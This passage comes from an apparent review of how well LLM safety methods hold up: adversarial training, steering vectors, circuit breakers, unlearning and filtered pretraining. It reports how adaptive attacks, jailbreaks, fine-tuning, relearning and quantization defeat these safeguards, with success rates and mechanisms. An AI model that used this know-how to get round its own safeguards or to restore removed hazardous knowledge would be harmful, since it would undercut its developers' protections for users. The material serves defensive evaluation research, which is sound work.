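The paper also uses a game to show why that distance matters. An evaluator has five test prompts, evenly spaced around a circle of length 1, and reveals one per round. The trainer can train on each revealed prompt and on copies of it shifted by a third of the circle. Each training point protects everything within a distance ε of it. A shifted copy lands at least 1/15 away from the nearest unseen test prompt, so if ε is below 1/15, the copies don't help and the trainer needs all five rounds to cover the test. If ε is slightly above 1/15, three rounds are enough.

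In both cases, the model eventually passes every test prompt, and the final score doesn't measure how much of the circle between those prompts is safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed benchmark can't distinguish a real fix from a memorized patch if the developer can train on its questions. To tell them apart, someone would have to write new prompts at known distances from the old ones.

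### Published defences against new attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that rely on training against known or generated attacks. Two of them, MetaSecAlign and StruQ, are meant to stop prompt injection. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark with fixed attacks, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ failed in every case they tried, and the third defence, circuit breakers, failed on 100% of harmful requests.

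Other types of defence did little better. Two methods add instructions or markers to help the model keep to the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three of the four separate filters failed in over 90% of attempts, while the fourth, PIGuard, failed in 71%.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to early image results, in which training on weak or precomputed attacks did not protect against stronger ones. They say that only training that optimizes new attacks as it runs has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches. Hu and colleagues' results illustrate this limit. CAT searches for a new perturbation at every update, but diffusion-written prompts still succeeded on 88% of the behaviours.

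### Defences with the same weaknesses

Trying several defences might seem to solve the problem, since an attack that gets past one could fail against the next. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives a reason for doubt. It tested eight purifiers, programs that clean an image before a classifier sees it. Some blur or compress the image, while others use a diffusion model to rebuild it. An ordinary gradient attack on the classifier succeeded against the purifiers 16% of the time on average. An attack tuned on one further purifier, a fast diffusion model, succeeded against the eight 79% of the time, with no access to them during tuning. (The paper's own averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, also include the classifier with no purifier.)

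The attacker had the same classifier as the defender in every test, which a real outsider might not have. Even with this advantage, attacks tuned on a simple blurring filter succeeded only 7% to 13% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers.

Attacks transferred much less often between adversarially trained classifiers. Attacks tuned on one succeeded against another 5.8% of the time on average, between a tenth and a third of the rate for attackers with direct access to the target. Even this small amount of transfer seems to come from the adversarial training, because attacks tuned on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded against an adversarially trained one only 0.4% of the time. Fenaux and colleagues likewise found that attacks tuned on defended models work better against defended targets than attacks tuned on ordinary models.

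The overlap was greatest among three adversarially trained image encoders for a vision-language model. For two of them, FARE and SimCLIP, attacks tuned and tested on the same encoder succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time, and attacks tuned on one and tested on the other succeeded about 90% as often. Both were fine-tuned from the same CLIP encoder, which may contribute to the overlap but can't fully explain it, because attacks tuned on CLIP itself almost never worked on either.

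Combining two defences that each score well may add little protection if similar training produced both. An attacker may also be able to practise on a public defence before attacking a private one.

### Did the extra strength cause the failures?

Most of these defences failed to stop an attack that would have worked without them. Diffusion-written prompts succeeded on 98% of behaviours in Llama 3 8B with no defence and on 94% with LAT, so even LAT helped slightly. Tramèr and colleagues' transferred attacks also did less damage to the network with masked gradients than to the undefended one. The masked network's high white-box score made its remaining weakness harder to notice, and may have discouraged people from looking for a better method, but it didn't create the weakness.

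A few results suggest that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to attacks it was not trained on. Kurakin and colleagues' trained network did slightly worse than an ordinary one against the basic iterative attack, with accuracy of 23.2% versus 25.9% at the largest perturbation. About a third of that gap was already present on unaltered images. In *CHASE*, the trained model refused 77% of translated requests from one collection, down from 92% before training, and the average harmfulness score rose from 0.04 to 0.12. On the other collection, training made the model refuse translated requests more often, so the harm from training may be limited or partly due to chance.

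If strength itself were harmful, the defences that did best against familiar attacks should do worst against new ones. Hu and colleagues used the same attacks on every defence, and their results for four earlier methods on Llama are too mixed to provide real support for this pattern. LAT was the weakest against both GCG and the new, diffusion-written prompts. Circuit breakers were the strongest against GCG, with 3% attack success, but second weakest against the new prompts, with 92%. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are "often among the easiest to break". However, they chose a different attack for each defence, warn that their results are not comparable across defences, and had no comparison group of defences with modest original scores.

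In the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues studied, more training with the same method made the model measurably worse on new images, and stopping sooner would have prevented the loss. Their method generated new attacks at every update, but always within the same small distance of the same images. More training helped when Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated their cycle, each time generating new attacks against the improved model. The average reduction in harmfulness grew from 43% after the first round to 76% after the third. More training seems to be safest when it keeps giving the model examples that differ from those it has already learned.

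## Representation edits on new inputs and under attack

Unlike adversarial training, steering has a simple setting for strength. A developer multiplies the steering vector by a chosen number before adding it to the activations, and can rerun the same test at each setting. Copying a vector into another model usually fails, whatever its strength, because the coordinates differ. In this section, the model stays the same and only the inputs or the attacker changes.

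### Computing and scaling a steering vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add a multiplier to the usual averaging recipe. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the model's average activations on texts that show the wanted behaviour and on texts that do not, the vector v and the edit are

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where h is the activation while the model runs and α is the multiplier.

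Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop refusing harmless requests. The developer takes two requests, pairs each once with a helpful answer and once with a refusal, and records the activations at one layer.

| Request | Helpful answer | Refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
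| Second | (6, 3) | (3, −1) | (3, 4) |
| Average | (5, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |

The steering vector is (3, 2). It moves a new request at (1, 1) to (4, 3) with a multiplier of 1, and to (7, 5) with a multiplier of 2.

### Why a larger multiplier does damage

Suppose the first number tracks the model's willingness to answer and the second tracks how casual its tone is. The vector changes both because the helpful answer to the second request happened to be more casual than the refusal. Doubling the multiplier therefore doubles the unwanted change in tone along with the wanted change in willingness. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that increasing the multiplier in ordinary steering raised the target and its side effects roughly in proportion. Steering with a correction for the overlap between directions still raised the target but kept the spillover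 below 50%.

A large multiplier can also push activations outside their normal range. If the first number normally lies between 0 and 6, the later layers were not trained to handle a 7. With a multiplier of 100, requests at (1, 1) and (−1, 2) move to (301, 201) and (299, 202), which are almost identical once the model rescales them to a standard length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large multipliers, the output depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a milder effect, in which steering draws the model's attention away from important words in the prompt. In its tests on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, larger multipliers improved steering slightly but reduced usefulness quickly and steadily.

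Finally, the first number starts at different values for different requests. If the model answers once that number reaches 4, a request that starts at 1 needs a multiplier of 1, one at 2.5 needs 0.5, and one at −2 needs 2. Any single setting will be too weak for some requests and needlessly strong for others. The right range also differs between models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) lists recommended settings for one steering method that run from 3–4 on Mistral 7B to 20–23 on Falcon 7B.

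Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out how fast the general damage grows. They studied a simplified model that predicts its training text perfectly, and proved that a small multiplier raises its average prediction error by about

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}V\alpha^2$$

where V measures how unevenly the vector changes the odds of different next tokens. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model already sits at the bottom of the error curve, where the slope is zero. Real models are not perfectly trained, but all eleven that they tested on a million tokens of web text showed the same U shape around zero.

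The intended effect starts differently because, in the same theory, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve that already has a slope at a multiplier of zero. If a small multiplier α brings a benefit of bα and damage of cα², the net benefit is greatest at α = b/(2c). A moderate setting then beats both a weak and a strong one, even though nothing has overfitted.

Experiments mostly find that stronger steering helps only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from flattery to talking like a pirate, with multipliers from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, scores for the target behaviour peaked at low to moderate settings and then fell, though a minority, mainly to do with formatting, gained from stronger steering. The coherence and relevance of the replies kept falling as the multiplier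 increased. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found a similar peak in the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama on two reasoning tests, although most of the settings it tried did better than no steering.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly saw the target concept rise and level off, without the later fall. The scoring may explain the difference, because they asked a judge model only whether the concept was present. At their highest setting, the most likely next words under an "evil" vector included "terror" and "murderous", and a string of such words might be judged evil even if it didn't answer the prompt. Bas and Novak's judge rated how fully a reply showed the trait, and gibberish is less likely to score well on that measure.

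### Which behaviours steer reliably

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to compute vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B, then tested each vector on 500 new questions. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already found that steering often has the opposite of its intended effect, and suggested that some vectors capture incidental features of the prompt template instead of the intended concept.

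Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues wrote the prompts in seven ways, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they worked and failed on much the same behaviours.

It did matter whether the individual differences pointed in similar directions. In the two-dimensional example they agree fairly well, since (3, 0) and (3, 4) have cosines of 0.83 and 0.94 with their average. Differences that point in many directions largely cancel, so their average is short and depends heavily on which examples were used. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four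 times as long for the least steerable.

Using a large multiplier to make up for a short vector also amplifies any noise in it. This may explain Bas and Novak's finding that, for a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples tolerated larger multipliers.

Two studies from 2026 tested such predictors on more models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a signal-to-noise ratio:

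$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two averages. The denominator is the sum of the two sets' variances over all dimensions. In the example, the squared distance is 13 and each set has a total variance of 2, so the ratio is 13 / (2 + 2) = 3.25. They compared this ratio with steerability, the slope of the line that best fits the average effect as the multiplier increases.

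*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how directly a concept can be read from a model's activations, by applying the model's final output layer to activations from an earlier layer and counting how often the correct next token ranked first. Bas and Novak examined a different possible predictor of steering success, the separation between the positive and negative examples, and their results differ sharply from Billa's.

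| Study | Models | Test material | Predictor | Correlation with steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Six, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety | Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model |
| Billa | Five, with up to 8 billion parameters | 24 concepts with two possible one-token answers | Readability by the output layer | 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model |
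| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | 50 behaviours in free-form replies | Separation of examples | −0.05 |

Bas and Novak's result is weak evidence against the other two studies. They did not divide the separation by the spread within each set, and their paper describes the measure as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another. They also scored free-form replies, while the other studies scored single answers, so the predictors may work only for short answers.

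Billa's high correlations need some caution too. The predictor and the steering effect both pass through the same output layer, so some agreement is built in. Across five more varied tasks, such as arithmetic and analogies, the correlation was only 0.18 and could easily be due to chance. The choice of layer also mattered. On the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, steering factual concepts worked at late layers but did nothing at the middle layer, where developers usually steer.

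Bhattarai and Alhanai offer the best explanation of why such measures work. In artificial activations they built with a known feature direction, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close the computed vector came to that direction. An unreliable vector is often a poor estimate of the right direction. However, the slope of a straight line can't show where an effect peaks, so a developer can't use a high steerability score to judge how far the multiplier can safely be raised.

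### Safe on plain requests, weaker under jailbreaks

Side effects matter most when they weaken another safeguard. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four open models, with two to eight billion parameters, to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They compared five kinds of edit. The first was the averaging recipe above. The second used the weights of a probe trained to tell the two sets of examples apart, the third optimized a vector to make the wanted replies likely, and the fourth combined the probe with the optimization. The fifth computed separate directions for mistaken and justified refusals, made the mistaken-refusal direction perpendicular to the other, and removed it from the activations.

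All five used examples meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. If an edit had a multiplier, the researchers used a validation set to choose the value that best kept harmless requests answered and harmful ones refused. They then tested 100 harmful requests, putting each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of every request. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with safety judged by Llama Guard 2.

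| Edit | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of averages | 92% | 93% | 27% |
| Probe direction | 94% | 87% | 25% |
| Optimized vector | 88% | 98% | 36% |
| Probe and optimization | 89% | 94% | 32% |
| Mistaken-refusal direction removed | 93% | 94% | 30% |

On plain harmful requests, only the probe direction lowered safety by more than chance could explain. With jailbreaks, every edit lowered safety by 19 to 30 percentage points. The drops on the other three models were smaller, at 5 to 18 points. General knowledge, arithmetic and fluency mostly held up, so the usual checks for side effects would have missed the problem. The researchers report a similar pattern for edits that make a model rely more on documents in its prompt. Those edits made the model easier to mislead with irrelevant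 text.

Their explanation is that jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, which brings the model's activations closer to those for harmless ones. For example, a model might refuse whenever some internal measure of harmfulness is above 2. A plain harmful request scores 5 and a disguised one scores 2.5. An edit that subtracts 1 from every score lowers these to 4 and 1.5, so the model still refuses the plain request but now answers the disguised one. Testing the model only on plain requests would miss this change.

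*Steering Externalities* (2026) found the same shrinking margin with vectors computed entirely from harmless data. Even steering a model to follow a format, which isn't intended to reduce refusals, made jailbreaks more effective. This is partly because such steering makes a compliant or structured opening more likely, and safety training depends heavily on the first few words of a reply.

Goyal and Daumé observe that the edits with the largest gains often had the largest losses. Calculated from their figures for five edits, the correlation between the gain in harmless requests answered and the loss of safety under jailbreaks is 0.90 on the larger Llama, 0.95 on Qwen 7B, 0.91 on Gemma 2B and 0.48 on the smaller Llama. On a second, harder set of harmless requests, the correlations are 0.64, 0.90, −0.20 and 0.43, in the same order. Each correlation rests on only five points and the results vary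 between models, so the evidence for the pattern is suggestive but far from firm.

Goyal and Daumé also ran the experiment without the examples of justified refusals, which allows a closer comparison. On all four models, the optimized vector became more effective but also reduced safety under jailbreaks by more. On Qwen, the gain in harmless requests answered rose from 4 to 10 points, and the loss of safety rose from 5 to 22. However, leaving out those examples could have weakened refusals directly, so the vector's greater strength may not have caused the additional loss of safety.

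### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers use training to build a representation edit into the weights, turning activations on harmful text to a right angle with their original direction. For example, if a harmful reply used to produce the activation (3, 4), training could change it to (−4, 3), which is at a right angle because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The later layers are still suited to activations like (3, 4), so the reply tends to become incoherent.

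This approach is more ambitious than training a model to refuse particular prompts, because it targets the harmful reply itself, however the attacker asked for it. But the training can only rotate activations that its examples produce, so it may miss those from a harmful reply that is in an unfamiliar style or follows an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Rotating a vector also doesn't erase the information in it, which matters if an attacker can retrain the model.

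Zou and colleagues reported large reductions in attack success, including against attacks not used in training. Later tests by Hu and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues confirmed this for GCG, but not for diffusion-written prompts or an adaptive attack, which nearly always succeeded. The early figures were low because the attacks were not designed around the defence. Limited access does not explain them, since GCG has full access to the gradients.

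The contrast is a reason to read the original scores cautiously, but it provides little evidence about the effect of strength. Both later evaluations tested finished models, and neither compared them with versions that had received lighter training. If heavier training had made the models more vulnerable to new attacks, these tests would not have shown it.

### A peak, high variance or an inverse relationship?

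The evidence suggests that a single steering vector works best at moderate strength. This differs from the claim about white-box peaks because the damage from too large a multiplier shows up on the model and inputs used for tuning. A developer who scores coherence as well as the target behaviour will see both fall and can lower the multiplier. The highest-scoring setting is a bad choice mainly when the score omits something the edit harms.

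Steering results vary widely between behaviours, and a strong average effect is usually a good sign. In Braun's thesis, steering backfired on about 10% to 23% of questions for the six most steerable behaviours and on around half for the six least steerable. Billa likewise found that concepts that were easier to read tended to give more intended effect per unit of disturbance on unrelated prompts, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65. Some of that correlation is automatic because the measure includes the intended effect, but there is no sign of an inverse relationship.

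Goyal and Daumé compared several edits and found that those that best reduced needless refusals also tended, as a side effect, to reduce safety under jailbreaks the most. They tested each edit at a single chosen strength. Measuring safety under jailbreaks with one vector at several multipliers would show whether strength itself causes the loss. They suggest that developers could include jailbreaks when choosing the vector or its multiplier, but warn that the result may not hold up against new ones.

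## Unlearning after fine-tuning and other changes

Further training may undo unlearning, as it may undo circuit breakers. Here the tuned setting is the model as the developer releases it, and the new setting is the same model after someone has fine-tuned it, compressed it or edited its weights.

### Removing knowledge or suppressing it

Suppose one part of a model adds 4 points to the score of a correct answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is above 2. A developer could lower the total to 0 either by removing this part or by training another part to subtract 4. In both cases, the model stops giving the answer. But if later training disturbs the part that subtracts, that model could give the answer again, while the model with the part removed would have to learn it from scratch.

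Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for these two patterns in real models. They measured how much each neuron (a single number in the activations) contributes to a correct answer by

$$A = h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

where h is the neuron's value and P the probability of the answer. A positive A means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative A that it works against it. If unlearning removed knowledge, the positive contributions should shrink. For most of the methods they tested, the negative contributions grew by more than the positive ones shrank, which suggests suppression.

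They then made a Llama and a Qwen model, each with three billion parameters, forget facts about celebrities. All seven unlearning methods reduced accuracy on those facts to 0%. The researchers retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. Depending on the method, accuracy rose to 15–68% on Llama and 5–53% on Qwen. Because every method had a perfect score before retraining, a developer could not have used that score to choose between them.

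The researchers' own method, which penalizes any growth in the negative contributions, allowed the least recovery. Retraining Qwen on 30% of the forgotten facts still raised accuracy on the others to 29%. Ordinary use can also bring knowledge back. The Llama models recovered 13% to 33% after training on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to celebrities.

Sometimes a developer only wants to suppress certain outputs. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) separates three aims of unlearning: making certain outputs unlikely, imitating a model that never saw the data, and resisting attempts to bring the knowledge back. Its method focuses on the first two, and fine-tuning still weakens the unlearning. However, a developer can save the weight change and often reapply it after fine-tuning. This could work for a company that sells fine-tuning through an API, but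 not for open weights, because an attacker has no reason to reapply the change.

### Relearning tests with held-out facts

When a relearning attack trains a model on the same facts it was made to forget, recovered accuracy is weak evidence that the model still contained them, because the training supplies the answers. Deeb and Roger designed a stricter test in 2024. The researcher makes the model forget a set of facts, retrains it on 80% of them, and tests it on the remaining 20%. The facts are meant to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help the model infer the others. If accuracy on the held-out facts recovers, the model presumably still contained them.

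A model can recover unlearned knowledge with very little training. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. Unlearning had lowered its score on the multiple-choice exam from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five samples of the text that unlearning was supposed to leave alone raised it to 62.4%.

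### The 0.1% threshold

The result closest to the claim about white-box peaks comes from Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They ran unlearning 50 times on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about cyberattacks. During each run, they tracked the model's prediction error on ordinary web text about computing, which unlearning was not supposed to affect. They recorded the model's accuracy on the cyberattack questions just before this error rose by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Finally, they attacked every model with the same kind of fine-tuning until more of it no longer helped the attack.

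The attacks raised accuracy again, but no higher than it had been when general error had risen by 0.1%. The forgetting achieved before that point survived, but the attacks could usually reverse the forgetting added later.

For example, suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% before the threshold and to 30% after it. The attack then brings it back to 45%. In general, if F₁ is the forgetting before the threshold, F₂ the forgetting after it, and the attack reverses all of F₂, then

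$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}$$

which is 15/30, or 0.5, in the example. This has the same form as the ratio g/(g + q) for attacks, with the late forgetting in the place of the quirks. A developer who stopped at the threshold would report half as much forgetting and keep all of it.

More forgetting therefore predicts a lower transfer ratio, consistent with the claim. It does not predict a worse result after the attack, because accuracy returns to 45% whether or not the developer continues past the threshold. The extra forgetting gains nothing and damages the model's general performance. This fits another of Sondej and Yang's experiments, in which accuracy after the attack was only slightly lower when they let general error rise by 1% instead of 0.1%. One possible reason is that accuracy had already fallen to the level of guessing, but they report that the model's probability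 of producing the harmful answers was still falling, so unlearning was still having an effect.

Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error. It is the highest one at which the pattern held in their runs, so the same runs can't also confirm it. All 50 runs used variants of their own method, on one model and one subject. A different model, or different text for measuring general error, could easily give a different threshold.

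There is some support elsewhere for the broader idea that forgetting is fragile when it damages the model's other knowledge. Deeb and Roger let general error rise by 5% and found that almost none of the forgetting survived. In Yang, Kim and colleagues' results, methods that did more damage to the facts the model was supposed to keep also tended to allow more recovery. Calculated from their figures, the correlation between accuracy on the kept facts and recovery is −0.61 on Llama and −0.78 on Qwen. Each correlation covers only seven methods, and the Llama figure depends heavily on the crudest one, which just raises the model's error on the facts to be forgotten.

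### Damage to shared representations

Sondej and Yang attribute the pattern to what unlearning changes in the model. There are many ways to stop a model from completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It could lose the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". Training makes whichever changes lower the probability of "Paris", including changes to representations the model needs for thousands of harmless sentences.

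Researchers compared the weight changes that unlearning different sentences would make in a small Llama model. The change for the English sentence about France's capital was 84% similar to the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only 16% similar to the change for the same fact about France in Russian. Unlearning a fact in English would therefore affect a different fact in similar words far more than the same fact in another language, so people may still be able to retrieve the fact by asking in Russian.

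This would explain why an attacker can recover forgotten facts by training on other facts. The attacker's text doesn't contain the held-out facts, but fine-tuning on it repairs the shared representations that unlearning damaged, so the facts that depended on them become usable again. If unlearning had changed only what was specific to each fact, training on other facts wouldn't restore the held-out ones.

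Their remedy, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes the shared part before making each change. The change to a layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients that come back to it. CIR assumes that whatever is common across many texts is irrelevant to any one fact. It finds the average activation and the main directions in which activations vary around it, and subtracts the activation's component along each:

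$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

where a is the activation, m̂ the direction of the average and p₁ to p_k the main directions of variation. CIR does the same to the gradients. In a simplified case, let the activations for the French and Spanish sentences be (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, almost entirely because of the shared 5. Without it they become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have nothing in common, so a change based on one no longer affects the other.

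In one comparison on the cyberattack questions, a model trained with the circuit-breaker objective alone had 57.2% accuracy after the fine-tuning attack. Adding CIR lowered this to 43.7%, and a further change to the objective lowered it to 37.4%. Guessing would give 25%. The advantage looks larger in the paper's headline figures, where CIR reduced accuracy after the attack 30 times as much as circuit breakers did on cyberattacks and 80 times as much on biology. These ratios are large mainly because circuit breakers barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches guessing, so a ratio of 80 means that circuit breakers lowered it by less than one point.

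The final tests of CIR covered 112 facts about biology and 165 about cyberattacks, and Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require removing orders of magnitude more. CIR suits knowledge because individual facts are rare in ordinary text. A tendency such as deceptiveness may depend on common representations, in which case CIR would protect the tendency instead of removing it.

### Rankings that change with the test

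Different unlearning methods withstand different changes. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in October 2025) benchmarked 12 methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 that was supposed to forget hazardous biology. It sorts the methods into three families. Divergence methods, the best known of which is negative preference optimization (NPO), push the model's outputs on the forgotten text away from what they were. Representation methods, including RMU and circuit breakers, disrupt the model's activations. Rejection methods train the model to say it doesn't know.

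NPO and RMU looked equally successful on the multiple-choice exam, with scores of 28% and 27%. The researchers also asked open questions and had another model judge whether each reply contained the correct answer. The correct answer appeared in 70% of the original model's replies, 16% of the RMU model's and 2% of the NPO model's. NPO's apparent advantage came partly from damage to the model's general abilities. One of its replies was a meaningless string repeated over and over, and it scored 46% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 60% for RMU.

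They then fine-tuned the models either for 100 steps on the forgotten text itself (in-domain relearning) or for 250 steps on unrelated data, which was school mathematics, film reviews or a test of logical inference. Relearning was the harsher test. Among methods with no special protection, the divergence family generally resisted it best. After unrelated fine-tuning the order could reverse, with RMU holding up better than NPO on the multiple-choice exam. A developer who ran only one of these tests could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

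NPO's resistance to relearning seems to conflict with Sondej and Yang's account, since NPO did far more general damage than RMU. This may be because the attack was short. Sondej and Yang trained until the attack stopped helping, while 100 steps may be too few to repair a badly damaged model. If so, NPO's advantage would shrink in a longer attack.

Fan and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. People routinely quantize models without intending to undo a safeguard. The table shows the results for models that were supposed to forget one set of books and remember another.

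| Method | Weights | Knowledge of forgotten books | Knowledge of kept books |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Full precision | 2.1 | 55.3 |
| NPO | 4 bits | 30.3 | 48.8 |
| RMU | Full precision | 24.4 | 59.6 |
| RMU | 4 bits | 8.2 | 25.8 |

At full precision, NPO had removed far more knowledge than RMU, and at 4 bits it had removed far less. The claim predicts this apparent reversal, but RMU's improvement is misleading because compression also destroyed more than half of the RMU model's knowledge of the books it should have kept. NPO's unlearning did weaken at 4 bits, though not with hazardous biology, where NPO scored 28% at every level of precision.

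Some methods also protect against later changes, for example by searching for weights where small shifts have little effect. Most of these designs helped against both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning. Resistance to optimized jailbreaks correlated more strongly with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning, probably because jailbreaks and relearning both directly target the forgotten subject.

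### Whether the test teaches the answers

Fan and colleagues ran their relearning attack on the forgotten text, so some of the apparent recovery may have been new learning. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues argued that even tests with held-out facts have this problem. They used a set of questions about invented authors and Phi-1.5, a small model released before the questions were written, so it could not have known the answers. Training it on some of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on the others. Questions generated by the same process probably share patterns that help a model guess, such as how the correct option is worded.

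Sondej and Yang found signs of this in their own results. The correct option was the longest in 52% of 21 cyberattack questions on which fine-tuning raised accuracy, but in only one of seven on which it did not. Their attack may therefore have taught the model to choose long answers as well as restoring old knowledge. If so, CIR removed more knowledge than its scores suggest.

Feng and colleagues raise a similar doubt about optimized prompts, which could in principle be long enough to contain the answers. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, a prompt of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's score on about 1,300 four-option biology questions to nearly 55%. Each answer takes two bits to specify, so specifying 55% of them takes about 1,430 bits. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits.

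That calculation shows only what is possible. The optimizer used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct way to learn the other answers. Feng and colleagues' follow-up is stronger evidence. They trained a small Llama on the exam until it had memorized the answers, then used seven questions to optimize a prompt on that model. The prompt raised the original Llama's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, so it must have supplied either knowledge or a better way of guessing. Either way, a higher score would not prove that an unlearned model had kept the facts.

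The answer format also matters. With one optimized prompt, an unlearned model chose the right letter on 53.9% of questions but wrote the right answer in its own words on only 26.3%. Feng and colleagues conclude that a test should add as little information as possible and match the way people will use the model.

The critique casts more doubt on small recoveries than on large ones. Five samples of general text are unlikely to have taught a model enough hazardous biology, or enough about guessing, to gain 32 points. A direct check would be to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model improves faster, the difference comes from something that unlearning did not remove.

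### Tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the model. Researchers usually measure it in steps or tokens of fine-tuning. In their review of open-weight safeguards, Casper and colleagues note that developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams test the defences, the best withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

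Defences designed to resist fine-tuning may not resist other attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that two such safeguards failed against simpler attacks that involve no training. On the largest model tested, the safeguard that had looked safer before the attacks failed more badly.

### Filtered pretraining

Instead of removing knowledge later, a developer can leave it out of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text about dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the collection. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated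 subjects.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The models' knowledge of the subject stayed low compared with that of models protected by circuit breakers. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models. Circuit breakers had scored better than filtering on the multiple-choice exam before any fine-tuning, but did worse afterward. Strength is unlikely to explain this reversal, since circuit breakers suppress knowledge that the model still has, while a filtered model has little to recover.

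Filtering has a different weakness in that the filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breakers prevented this, and combining them with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the passage supplied. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, or for some narrow topics.

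Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the main result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They argue that the filtered models' resistance depends on the particular set of weights each model happens to have. Many different sets of weights compute the same outputs but respond differently to training. For instance, if a model's output is the product of its two weights, (2, 6) and (3, 4) both give 12, but adding 1 to the first weight raises the output to 18 for (2, 6) and to 16 for (3, 4).

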